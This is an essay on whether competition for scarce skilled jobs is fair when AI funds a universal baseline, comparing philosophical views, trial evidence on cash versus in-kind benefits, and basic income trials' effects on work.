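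## Whether a contest for rare skills is fair

A skill earns a premium only while few people have it, so most people can't earn more this way, however hard they try. If one adult in ten can do something valuable, any of the other nine might learn it and earn more, but if all nine do, the premium disappears. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar situation in 1983. Ten people are locked in a room with one key, which will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave, but only if the others stay. Similarly, a promise that anyone can earn more may be true of each person individually but not of everyone together.

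### Ten people and two jobs

Suppose ten people want the same two well-paid jobs, and employers choose the most skilled. The applicants' skill scores run from 10 down to 1, so the jobs go to the people with 10 and 9. The person with 8 takes a year-long course that adds 3 points, which would put her ahead of both. The others take the course too, so scores now run from 13 to 4 and the same two people get the jobs. All ten have spent a year on the course, but either winner would have lost her job if she alone had skipped it. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) compared this kind of competition to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view, and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

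The example leaves out what the training produces. Suppose each course costs 10, or 100 in total. If the training raises the output of the two job-holders by 20 each and does nothing for the other eight, the group has spent 100 to gain 40. If it also helps the other eight produce 10 more each in their own jobs, the total gain is 120, so the training is worthwhile even though everyone's rank stays the same. AI makes the wasteful outcome more likely, because machines may already do all the other work in which the eight could use their training.

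The economist Fred Hirsch called such jobs positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as old master paintings, land by the sea and leadership posts. Competing for them doesn't create more of them, so access depends on who ranks highest in something else, usually money or qualifications. Employers with too many applicants screen them harder, and people need more and more education for the same job. People who simply want an interesting job will compete in this way too, so the contest doesn't depend on envy. Hirsch called this a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly true when supply can grow a little.

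Hirsch expected growth to make the problem worse, because once people have enough food and clothing, they want things that growth can't multiply. If he was right, a generous baseline would leave more people with the time and security to compete for the same few positions. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a Norwegian discussion paper, disputes part of this. It argues that as a society gets richer, status can become so expensive compared with other things that people pursue it less, so we can't assume that richer societies will be more obsessed with it. This is a good reply about status symbols, but it applies less well to the eight people without one of the two jobs, who may want the work itself.

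### How much the winners should keep

Suppose AI profits give each of the ten people a baseline worth 20. The two jobs pay 100 each, and the people who hold them would stay for as little as 40, which includes some compensation for their years of training. The other eight earn nothing. Any tax on the two jobs funds a larger baseline for all ten.

| Tax on the two jobs | Baseline per person | Total income of each job-holder |
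|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 30% | 26 | 96 |
| 60% | 32 | 72 |
| 70% | 20 | Nobody takes the jobs |

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. He would therefore have seen no injustice in the gap between 20 and 120 itself. But by "enough" he meant an amount with which a person could reasonably be content, which is more than Gough's threshold for avoiding serious harm. If enough is 25, the untaxed society fails his test.

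Positional goods complicate Frankfurt's view. If the two job-holders outbid everyone else for the flats near the hospital, then how much income the others need depends on how much the job-holders earn. Frankfurt could still say that the problem is the lack of a flat, not the gap in income, but the state might have to reduce the gap to fix it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls allowed inequalities of income only if they do as much as possible for the worst off. Of the four tax rates, he would choose 60 percent, because the baseline is highest there. At 70 percent everyone is equal, but even the poorest are worse off than at 60 percent. Rawls gave priority, however, to the principle that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever family they come from, so a large baseline would not justify a contest that only rich children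 could enter.

If AI left only two jobs for ten people, Rawls's theory would be harder to apply to the eight without jobs. Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Thomas (2020) explains in *Full Employment, Unconditional Basic Income, and the Keynesian Critique of Rentier Capitalism* that Rawls thought of the worst off as people who work and do their full share, and that he wanted the state to secure full employment. A government following Rawls would therefore have to create work for the other eight or stop expecting them to work.

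Robert Nozick would choose no tax at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to start from whatever distribution of money they consider fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick considered the result just because the fans chose how to spend their own money. The state could restore the original distribution only by repeatedly interfering with people's choices.

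This is a strong defence of a cellist whose listeners could have stayed at home. It is a weaker defence of a doctor whose patients would happily use an AI but have to pay her because using one is illegal. Cohen raised a different objection, that Chamberlain's fortune may give him power over people who never bought a ticket, including the fans' children.

Nozick's argument is also an objection to funding the baseline through taxes. He thought taxes on earnings were on a par with forced labour, and the owners of an AI company could say that their customers paid as willingly as Chamberlain's fans. He would not have objected to a baseline that the owners chose to fund, but Trammell and Ho rank this arrangement lowest because the owners could stop giving.

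### Sharing the value of scarce jobs

Van Parijs agrees with Rawls that the baseline should be as high as possible, but he would also pay it to people who choose to surf rather than work, because getting a good job is partly luck and other people would like to have that job. According to *Who Exploits Who* (2024), he treats jobs to some extent like land or inherited technology. Competition for workers is imperfect, so many salaries include economic rent, and he thinks the state can tax that rent without exploiting anyone.

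In the example, each job pays 100 to someone who would do it for 40, so the rent is 60. The two jobs yield 120 in rent, or 12 for each of the ten people. Van Parijs would share the money even with someone who wants neither job, because she leaves more work available to the others. Thomas quotes him as saying that people who give up their share of a scarce asset should not "be deprived of a fair share of its value".

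Talent is only one source of these rents. A firm may pay more than it needs to fill a post so that its staff work hard and fear losing their jobs, and it doesn't hire equally able outsiders who would accept less. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, discuss a suggestion that each type of job should in effect have its own auction to reveal its rent. They prefer to set predictable taxes that fund the highest baseline the economy can sustain, and to let wages adjust to it. This is more practical, since no official can know that a particular surgeon would work for 40. Some workers will therefore keep part of their rent, which Van Parijs and Vanderborght accept for the sake of efficiency, not because they consider it fair.

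In an essay for Boston Review (2000), Van Parijs extended the point about luck to mathematical ability, good looks and even ambition, all of which depend heavily on who a person's parents are. He does not object to such luck if people share it fairly, and thinks a fair division must at least guarantee everyone a modest part.

Many people will still resent paying for someone who surfs instead of working. In BIEN's summary of his objection, the social policy scholar David Piachaud distinguishes people who can't find work from people who don't want it. He argues that those who choose leisure value it at least as much as the wage they turn down, so they have lost nothing. The distinction makes sense when most people who want a job can get one, but if there were only two jobs for ten people, nobody could tell which of the eight without work would have refused it.

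As AI takes over more work, the moral case for sharing job rents gets stronger, but there may be less money to share. In Restrepo's example, wages eventually fell to 0.5 percent of all income. Even a 100 percent tax on those wages would add almost nothing to the baseline, and the larger question of fairness would concern the owners of the computers.

### Losing after a fair chance

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks arguments about luck miss the purpose of equality. She complains in *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that supporting able-bodied surfers who won't work makes egalitarians seem to favour irresponsibility. She wants a society in which nobody has to bow to anyone else. She imagines a government office posting compensation to citizens with letters that would insult them, however generous the cheque, by explaining that they are too untalented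 for anyone to want their work.

Universal basic provision could easily convey the same message by treating the baseline as what people get when they have no skill worth buying. Anderson would instead guarantee whatever people need to take part in society as equals, such as health care and education, and she accepts unequal incomes above that. Pomona College's course notes for *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* discuss people who could not live as social equals even with good care, such as some who are terminally ill, and suggest that there are humanitarian reasons to help them that have nothing to do with equality. Anderson also expected most able-bodied adults to earn their income by doing a job responsibly, if one was available. Widespread automation would make it unsafe to assume that jobs are available, which would remove much of her disagreement with Van Parijs about who should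 be paid.

The British sociologist Michael Young worried about how a contest open to everyone would affect people's standing. His 1958 satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* describes a future Britain that ranks people by intelligence and effort. The winners believe they deserve everything they have, while the losers, many of whom become servants to the clever, can no longer blame an unfair system. The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar argument about the present in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). He thinks even a perfect meritocracy would encourage arrogance in the successful and humiliation in everyone else, although nobody earns their talents or chooses to live at a time when those talents pay.

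A guaranteed baseline partly answers the concern that a contest for rare skills is unfair, because it limits what people lose if they fail. Someone who couldn't make a living as a cellist would keep her home and her doctor, and could refuse to become a servant. The baseline wouldn't remove the humiliation of losing, and might deepen it, because a person who has had a free home, a free education and a free AI tutor has fewer excuses. But winners may find it harder to feel superior if everyone knows that a machine could do their work better.

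Sandel suggests that elite universities should admit people by lottery from all the applicants who are good enough. The same method could work for scarce jobs, and it would limit the waste that Hirsch described. If five of ten applicants can do the work well and employers draw two of their names, nobody improves their chances by training for another year after reaching the required standard. However, employers would sometimes pass over the best candidate, which matters more for a surgeon than for a museum guide.

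### Who gets to become an inventor

Young imagined a contest that found the most able people. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three co-authors tested how far this is true of American inventors. They linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors. For a much smaller group, born in the early 1980s, they also had data on parents' incomes. Children whose parents were in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families, at rates of roughly eight in 1,000 and fewer than one in 1,000.

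Differences in early ability explain only part of the gap between children from richer and poorer families in how likely they are to become inventors. Among children in New York City, maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of it. Children near the top of the class in maths were much more likely than others to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off.

Growing up around inventors seems to have a large effect on who becomes an inventor and in what field. Among adults living in Boston, those raised in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology, and those raised in Minneapolis, which has many medical device companies, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to go on to invent in a field if women in their area had done so, while male inventors had no such effect on them. The researchers calculated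 that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

A baseline of housing, food and AI would therefore not be enough to open this contest. It would help a talented teenager stay in education, but she might still never meet an inventor. Apprenticeships and mentors would address that more directly. An AI tutor could teach her the mathematics, but the study can't show whether it could also replace knowing an inventor, because the people it follows grew up before such tutors existed. Unlike the course in the ten-person example, wider access to invention would probably leave almost everyone better off, because one person's useful invention doesn't take the place of another's.

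### When money can buy talent

Talented people without money can rise today partly because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The essay predicting that prices will survive AGI bases a bleak argument on this. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Rich investors often can't recognise exceptional ability, there is little of it to hire, and the people who have it often care more about their own projects than about pay. Investors therefore have to offer founders and star researchers very good terms.

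If AI could replace human work, people with capital could buy rare skills without hiring the people who have them. Once one AI is an outstanding researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of it, and the copies have no artistic vision or ambitions of their own to conflict with the owner's. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies staffed by AI without finding a single human founder. People who begin with capital would keep their lead, because everyone else would have nothing to offer that AI couldn't provide more cheaply. Politics might be the main exception, since voters will probably want to elect human beings.

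The essay assumes that a basic income already exists and that nobody is hungry. It objects that children's place in society would depend on what their parents owned when AI took over, a problem that a basic income alone doesn't solve.

Cheap AI talent could also help people with little money. If a month's work by an excellent AI team cost 100, a woman living on a cash baseline could try out her idea without persuading an investor. Even according to the essay, current AI makes it easier to start a company, and the start-ups that Tawil describes earned more after learning to use it. But a rich competitor who saw her idea succeed could put a thousand such teams to work on it the next day. Her chances depend on whether good ideas stay scarce or only computing power does. Large fortunes don't always last, because heirs divide and waste them and governments can tax them.

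### What would make the contest defensible

| View | What the contest needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Everyone has an amount they can reasonably be content with | Winners bid up rents until the baseline no longer covers a decent home |
| Rawls | Equal talent has equal prospects, and high pay raises the baseline as far as it can | Only some families can afford the training or know people in the field |
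| Nozick | Customers pay willingly, and nobody gained their property by force or fraud | The law forces people to buy from humans, or taxes earnings to fund the baseline |
| Van Parijs | The state shares the rents from scarce jobs with everyone, including people who don't want the jobs | Job-holders keep the rents, or taxes are so high that nobody trains |
| Anderson | People on the baseline can speak, vote and refuse orders as equals | Winners buy political influence, or officials treat recipients as failures |
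| Young and Sandel | Winners recognise their luck, and people respect contributions that the market doesn't reward | Employers and schools treat success as proof of a person's worth |

A country could largely meet all of these conditions except Nozick's. It could tax AI profits and the income from scarce jobs to fund a generous baseline. It could also pay for apprenticeships in poorer areas and choose by lottery where many applicants are good enough. Nozick would reject the taxes, though he would support repealing licensing laws that protect human professionals from AI.

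Rawls's condition of equal prospects is the hardest to meet under full automation. Free training gives poorer people little chance to rise if anyone who can buy enough computing power can get the same skill from a machine. Poorer people would also need capital, and Rawls favoured spreading its ownership across all citizens, individually or collectively.

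## Goods or cash: what theory and trials show

People who don't get scarce jobs would live mainly on the baseline, so whether it comes as goods or cash matters most to them. Economists have a simple argument for giving cash, and four main reasons the argument can fail. Governments have tested some of those reasons on a large scale, though mostly with food and in poor places.

### Why cash is usually at least as good

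A family that receives money can buy the same food the state would have given it, or something it likes better. So by the family's own preferences, cash is worth at least as much as goods of equal cost. In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, a survey of the theory and evidence, Currie and Gahvari (2008) point out that the two differ only if people can't easily resell the goods, because goods that anyone can sell at full price are equivalent to cash.

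Suppose two households each have 500 a month. One is a large family that spends 30 percent of its budget on food, and the other is a couple who grow their own vegetables and spend 10 percent. The state offers each household either 100 in cash or food worth 100.

| | Food | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Large family, before | 150 | 350 |
| Large family, with cash | 180 | 420 |
| Large family, with free food | 180 (100 free, 80 bought) | 420 |
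| Couple, before | 50 | 450 |
| Couple, with cash | 60 | 540 |
| Couple, with free food | 100 (all free) | 500 |

The large family already spent more than 100 on food, so the free food leaves it with 100 more to spend on other things, just as cash would. The couple end up with 40 more food than they would have chosen with cash, and 40 less of everything else. If the extra food is worth half its price to them, a gift that cost the state 100 is worth 80 to the couple.

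American food stamps mostly resemble the large family's case. Families typically receive stamps worth less than their food budget, and Currie and Gahvari cite Hoynes and Schanzenbach's finding that an extra dollar of stamps raises food spending as much as an extra dollar of cash. Some households have to buy more food than they want, but according to Whitmore they tend to spend the excess on things like soft drinks.

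Free housing is harder to get right, because a tenant can't pay a little extra for another bedroom. Someone who wants a bigger flat has to turn down the free one and lose its entire value. In the standard theory, everyone would therefore prefer cash to a free flat of a fixed size, except people who would have rented that exact flat anyway.

### Goods that only the needy will take

In 1982, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an unattractive gift can be useful to a government that doesn't know who is poor. Everyone has a reason to claim to be poor if the government offers cash, but richer people won't bother to wait in a long queue for a plain meal, so the government can spend more on those who do.

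Currie and Gahvari describe Jacoby's study of a free but bland lunch supplement in Jamaica. Fewer than 60 percent of children took part, and poorer children were much more likely to do so, which is what the theory predicts. But the supplement cost $400 a year and families valued it at about $158. If 55 percent of children took part, the programme spent $220 for every child, including those who refused it. Giving every family $158 per child would have cost less, and the families who took the lunches would have been just as well off by their own valuation. (A child may benefit from lunch in ways the parents don't count.)

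This reason mostly disappears if the baseline is universal, because nobody has to prove they are poor. It also conflicts with the Autonomy Institute's idea of "public luxury", which is meant to attract everyone.

Difficult application forms are a worse way to select people, because they often keep out those in greatest need. Automatic enrolment avoids this. Nearly all elderly Americans have the optional outpatient coverage in Medicare, their public health insurance. They have to pay premiums for it, but they are enrolled unless they file a form to refuse it.

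### Effects on local prices

Cash increases demand in local shops and can push up prices. Free goods also leave people with more to spend, but they add to the supply, so prices should be lower than under cash. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, explain why this difference matters most where few shops compete. In one simple model, the price is p = (d + Nc)/(N + 1), where N is the number of shops, c is their cost per item, and d is the price at which customers would stop buying.

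If c is 10 and d is 40, a single shop charges 25 and nine competing shops charge 13. If free food parcels then reduce d to 35, the single shop cuts its price by 10 percent, to 22.50, and the nine shops cut theirs by about 4 percent, to 12.50.

The Mexican government compared food with cash when it introduced a food programme in 208 poor villages in the south. It randomly chose half the villages to receive monthly boxes of rice, beans, oil and other packaged food. A quarter received 150 pesos a month per household in cash, and the rest received nothing. About nine in ten households in the food and cash villages qualified, so the benefit was nearly universal.

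The boxes lowered the prices of the foods they contained by 3.7 percent, and the effect lasted throughout the 8 to 22 months of data. Cash did not detectably raise prices. Nearly all of the difference came from the less developed villages, where the boxed foods were 5 percent cheaper than they would have been under cash. The lower prices hurt local sellers there but gave buyers an extra benefit worth about 14 percent of the aid, though this estimate is imprecise.

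The trial also provides a real example of the household budgets above. A box would have cost 206 pesos in the shops. Households would have bought 116 pesos' worth of the contents anyway, ate another 35 pesos' worth that they wouldn't have bought, and presumably resold the other 55. Cunha and colleagues assume that the extra food, whether eaten or resold, was worth a third of its shop price to the household. That makes the box worth about 146 pesos, or 71 percent of its shop price. If the extra food was worth nothing to the household, the figure is 56 percent.

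The boxes were less wasteful than this suggests, because the government bought the food wholesale for about 150 pesos. It estimated that delivery cost 30 pesos per box, compared with 20 for each cash payment.

| | Cost to the government | Value to the household | Value per peso spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food box | 180 | 146 | 0.81 |
| Cash | 170 | 150 | 0.88 |

Cash was slightly better value than the food box, though in the less developed villages lower prices could have made the box better for buyers. Families who received cash spent about two-thirds of it on food anyway.

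In a rich country with competing supermarkets, free food would probably have little effect on prices. Housing could be different, because new public homes can relieve a shortage, but only if private firms don't build fewer homes in response. Currie and Gahvari cite one American estimate that every 100 subsidised homes displaced 25 private ones, and another that every three government homes displaced two. At those rates, the 1.5 million free homes in the 2017 British plan would add between 500,000 and 1.1 million homes to the total. They also cite a 1999 American study, which found that ordinary public housing did add to the supply of affordable homes, perhaps because private developers had little interest in building for the same tenants.

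Paying people's bills without adding supply can raise prices. Medicare may have raised American health care prices this way, because insured elderly patients had less reason to care what treatment cost.

### Protection against price rises

A family with a free ration of ten kilos of rice gets the same amount whatever the price. A family with 100 in cash can buy twenty kilos when rice costs 5 a kilo, but fewer than seven when it costs 15. If the two prices are equally likely, the ration is worth 100 on average, the same as the cash, but it is worth most when food is hardest to afford.

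*In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* (Gadenne, Norris and colleagues, 2024) shows that receiving goods protects people against price changes if an extra rupee does a family more good when prices are high (a positive covariance between the price and the marginal utility of income). This is likely for a labourer who buys rice, but perhaps not for a farmer who sells it.

A study in India, described in VoxDev's *In-kind transfers as insurance*, tested this using missing calories as a sign of need. When the price of rice rose by 10 percent, the share of households below a minimum calorie level rose by 1.1 percentage points, with the whole increase among poor and rural households. When the subsidised grain programme became more generous, people ate more, and how much they ate depended less on market prices. This is good evidence that rations work as insurance, but the study compared larger rations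 with smaller ones, so it doesn't show that rations beat cash of equal cost.

Cash could offer the same protection if the government raised payments whenever local prices rose. IGC's *In-kind transfers as insurance* explains that this would require measuring local prices accurately and very frequently, which is difficult in rural India. It would be easier in a country that already tracks rents and energy bills every month.

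Recipients sometimes want the insurance that payment in food provides against rising food prices. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2020), in *Beneficiary Views on Cash and In-Kind Payments*, found that most people in a large Ethiopian programme preferred to receive at least part of their payment in food, even though collecting food took more time. More of them wanted food when its price went up. People who lived near markets or had more secure food supplies were more likely to want cash.

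The argument reverses for anything that AI makes cheaper, since people with cash keep the saving.

### Benefits to children and to other people

So far, this section has valued benefits only by what they are worth to the recipient. Currie and Gahvari think the main reason governments provide goods rather than cash is that taxpayers also care what recipients consume. The economist James Tobin called one form of this "specific egalitarianism", in which people don't mind unequal incomes but want everyone to have adequate food, medical care and housing. Many people hold this view, and it is very close to the thinking behind universal basic provision.

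In one of their examples, a rich person has 525, a poor person has 100, and the rich person gets some satisfaction from seeing the poor person eat. The government taxes the rich person 125. If it gives the poor person the money, he has 225 and spends half, 112.50, on food. If it gives him 125 worth of food instead, he eats all of it and keeps his own 100 for other things. He would prefer the money, but the rich person prefers giving food and may be willing to pay more tax for it.

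American spending fits this pattern. In 2002 dollars, cash welfare for poor families fell from $26.2 billion in 1980 to $11.1 billion in 2002, while food stamps grew from $20.1 billion to $21.7 billion. Farming interests had joined advocates for the poor in defending the stamps. But a cash tax credit for people with jobs grew about eightfold over the same period, so voters may object more to giving cash to people who don't work than to cash itself.

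The case for supplying goods is stronger for children, because their parents decide how to spend the money. An American programme that gives mothers and young children packages of healthy food, worth about $35 a month, improved children's nutrition. Much larger cash payments had no effect on birth weight in a 1993 study by Currie and Cole, though that is only one outcome. Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, raised their test scores and made them more likely to finish high school. Families without a place generally chose lower-quality care.

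### How the benefit reaches people

The largest of these trials suggests that delivery can matter as much as the choice of benefit. Indonesia replaced subsidised rice, which local officials handed out, with electronic vouchers for rice and eggs that people could use at private shops and other agents. It randomly chose which of 105 districts would switch first. The programme covered more than 3.4 million households (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021, *Food vs. Food Stamps*).

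*Electronic Food Vouchers* (2023), the published version, reports that targeted households received 46 percent more assistance in voucher districts. Poverty fell by 20 percent among households that had been in the poorest 15 percent. People also got better rice and ate more eggs. The 2021 version adds that administrative costs fell and that rice prices hardly changed, apart from modest increases in remote villages.

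Since the vouchers bought only rice and eggs, the trial didn't compare food with cash. The poorest gained mainly because more of the aid reached households on the official list. Benjamin Olken, one of the economists, acknowledged to MIT News (2023) that other people lost out as a result. A universal baseline would have no such list, but it would still need a reliable way to deliver each person's full share.

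### What health insurance is worth to the people who get it

In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to allocate a limited number of places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. *The Value of Medicaid* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, 2019) uses the lottery to estimate what the insurance was worth to recipients. It concludes that low-income uninsured adults would pay between $0.50 and $1.20 for each dollar of the insurance's resource cost.

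Medicaid's resource cost is much less than what the government spends, because people without insurance already received some care, and hospitals, charities or relatives paid much of the bill. About 60 cents of each dollar of Medicaid spending goes to those who had been paying. For every $100 the government spends, the resource cost is therefore about $40, and recipients value their insurance at between $20 and $48. A 2015 version of the study, which compared that value directly with government spending, estimated it at roughly $20 to $40.

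Cash would probably have been worth more to many of these adults, but this is weak evidence against free health care in general. As Finkelstein told MIT News, they already had "a fair amount of implicit insurance". Medicaid would be worth more where hospitals turned away people who couldn't pay. What people would pay also depends on how much money they have, so poor people can't offer much even for something very useful. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, adds that too few participants were seriously ill to show how Medicaid affected their health.

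Cash may also fail to buy good insurance. Suppose three people expect medical bills of 200, 400 and 600, and each would pay up to 20 percent more than their expected bill for insurance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge the average, 400. The healthiest person won't pay more than 240, so she leaves. The average for the other two is 500, which is more than the 480 the next person will pay, so he leaves too. Only the sickest person stays insured, at 600. Economists call this adverse selection. A public scheme that includes everyone avoids it, but giving each person another 400 in cash might not.

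### How far services reduce inequality

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 13 percent of GDP on education, health care, social housing, childcare and care for the elderly. *The impact of publicly provided services on the distribution of resources*, an OECD paper, calculates that counting these services raises average household income from about $22,000 to $28,000. The services reduce inequality by a fifth to a third, depending on the measure.

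Equal cash payments would reduce inequality too, because any benefit worth the same to everyone raises a low income by a larger percentage. *Money or Kindergarten?* compares cash and services for families with young children in OECD countries. Each made up 7 to 8 percent of the families' income, and both reduced inequality. The cash reduced child poverty by a third.

As in the UCL comparison of services with cash, the findings depend heavily on how researchers value a service. A pensioner who has a heart operation worth 20,000 is not 20,000 richer than her healthy neighbour. Equal entitlement also doesn't guarantee equal use. Research on Britain's National Health Service suggests that richer patients receive more care than equally ill poorer patients, perhaps because they find it easier to take time off work and to deal with doctors.

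### Sorting the contents of a baseline

The table gives my best reading of which form suits each part of a baseline in a rich country. 

| Part of the baseline | Better form | Main reason | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Public service or insurance | Private insurance can fail, and needs vary greatly | How much people value it when they have no other source of care |
| Schools and preschool | Public service | Children benefit, but parents control the money | How much parents would buy if they had the cash |
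| Food | Cash, plus meals for children | Most families would buy the food anyway | Whether remote areas need direct supplies |
| Housing | New public homes where there is a shortage, otherwise cash | Building can lower rents, but free flats suit few people exactly | How many private homes public building displaces |
| Local transport | Unclear | A bus route needs many passengers, but some people never take the bus | How recipients value a free pass compared with its cost |
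| Access to AI | Unclear | The state may get a discount, but people's needs differ | Whether people would choose the access or the money |
| Clothes, presents and other personal spending | Cash | Tastes differ, and competing shops sell these things | How large the payment should be |

The housing recommendation is less certain than those for health care and food, because none of these trials compared a free flat with its value in cash. The case for building also depends on whether a shortage of land or planning permission would stop private firms from building the homes themselves.

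None of the trials tested access to AI, the part of the baseline that Suleyman emphasises. In theory, AI access resembles food more than housing, because people could pay extra for a better model without giving up the free one. If nearly everyone would spend 20 a month on AI anyway, free access and 20 in cash would have almost the same effect. The state might still save money by buying in bulk, as Mexico did with food. A simple trial could give randomly chosen adults a subscription, offer to buy it back at various prices, and record how many accepted at each price.

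## Whether a baseline weakens work and learning

Someone with a secure home and enough to eat needs a wage less, so she may work fewer hours or stop working. The baseline could make her more or less likely to train. It would support her through two years of learning a trade, and she wouldn't lose her home if she failed, but she would also need the higher pay less. If AI pays for the baseline, a country can probably manage with people working somewhat less. But if people stop learning scarce skills, few of them will earn the higher incomes that the proposal promises.

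### The main cash programmes

| Programme | Who received it | Payment | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | Employment down 4.1 percentage points |
| Germany | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No detectable change in employment |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed adults | €560 a month for two years | No detectable change in the first year |
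| GiveDirectly, Kenya | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | Same total work, more self-employment |
| Alaska | Nearly every resident | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | No detectable change in employment, more part-time work |

Sam Altman helped to fund the OpenResearch trial, which ran from November 2020 to October 2023. The trial compared people who received a larger monthly payment with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimated that the larger payment led recipients to work about 1.3 hours a week less and their partners to cut their hours by a similar amount. These figures come from a January 2026 revision. For every extra dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less, leaving it 72 cents better off. Leisure increased more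 than any other use of time.

Recipients in this trial spent longer out of work between jobs, but the jobs they took were no better, and the researchers could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. This does not support Van Parijs's expectation that people with a basic income will hold out for better jobs. A thousand people spread across two states could not force employers to improve their jobs, as a universal payment might, but they could have moved to better jobs that already existed.

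The money had no significant effect on degrees either. Recipients in their twenties seemed to study more and cut back on work more than older recipients, but both patterns could be due to chance. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. Any effect on those children's careers would take much longer than three years to appear.

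In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) estimated that the German trial's payments reduced working time by about 1.3 hours a week, the same as in the American trial. The Brussels Times, however, reported that recipients neither quit their jobs nor reduced their hours. Because the German trial had only 107 recipients, the true effect could be anything from about three hours less to half an hour more, so the estimate was not statistically significant. Employment hardly changed, but the researchers could rule out only effects larger than 5 percentage points, so a fall as large as the American one remains possible. The share of recipients in training or education rose by almost 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though this could also be due to chance.

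Finland's trial, in 2017 and 2018, mainly changed the reward for taking a job. The €560 replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the payment if they found it. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) found no significant change in days worked during the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had by then tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the difference is hard to interpret. People did not give up on work when they no longer had to look for it, and letting them keep the payment did little to increase employment.

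In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised monthly payments for 12 years in 44 villages and for two years in 80 others, while adults in another 71 received a single large payment. Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues (2023) found that after about two years, people had moved from wage work to running small businesses. The 12-year promise led to more new businesses than the two-year one, although both groups had received the same amount by then. The villages were very poor, and many people had lacked the money to start a business, so the result may not apply to rich countries.

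Alaska's dividend is much smaller than the American and German payments, but it has lasted for decades. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Marinescu, which found no effect on employment and a 1.8 percentage point rise in part-time work. One possible reason is that residents spend the dividend at local businesses, which then hire more staff. A trial that pays a few people in a large city would miss this effect.

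### Why small pilots and large ones disagree

American cities and charities started at least 122 cash pilots between 2017 and 2025, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots. Its review includes studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts.

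Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, used only the 30 randomised trials with published employment results. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points across the 30 trials, but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government.

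Chance probably explains much of the disagreement among the trials. A typical trial had about 150 recipients and a comparison group of 175. If roughly half of each group would normally have jobs, and the payments really lowered employment by 3 percentage points, a trial of that size could easily find anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 8. The actual estimates ranged from a fall of 19 to a rise of 20. Corinth and Mayhew's average gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Weighting the trials by their number of recipients changes the average from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of about 0.4.

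Missing survey answers are another problem. If 50 out of 100 recipients have jobs, and 20 of those without jobs stop answering, researchers would record an employment rate of 62.5 percent instead of 50. This would distort the result if the comparison group lost different kinds of people. The average trial lost 37 percent of its participants, and the largest, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent, so a large sample doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

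The OpenResearch trial deserves the most weight because 96 percent of participants answered its final survey and because it also used employers' reports to state agencies. The surveys showed a fall in employment of 2.3 percentage points, the employers' reports showed 6.6, and the main estimate, which combined the two, was 4.1. The employers' reports omit some gig and contract work, so they may exaggerate the fall. But nearly all the other pilots relied on surveys alone, so they may have missed part of it.

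### Free housing and health care

More than 82,000 people applied for rent vouchers in Chicago in 1997, and a lottery decided their places on the waiting list. *The Effects of Housing Assistance on Labor Supply* (Jacob and Ludwig, 2012) found that using a voucher lowered employment among working-age, able-bodied adults by about 4 percentage points and lowered their earnings by about 10 percent. The fall in employment is close to the one in the OpenResearch trial.

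A universal free flat might reduce work less than the vouchers did. Voucher holders generally paid about 30 percent of their income in rent, so their rent rose by about 30 for every extra 100 they earned, whereas the rent on a free flat would stay at zero. Jacob, Kapustin and Ludwig (2015) later found that the vouchers had little or no effect on children's schooling.

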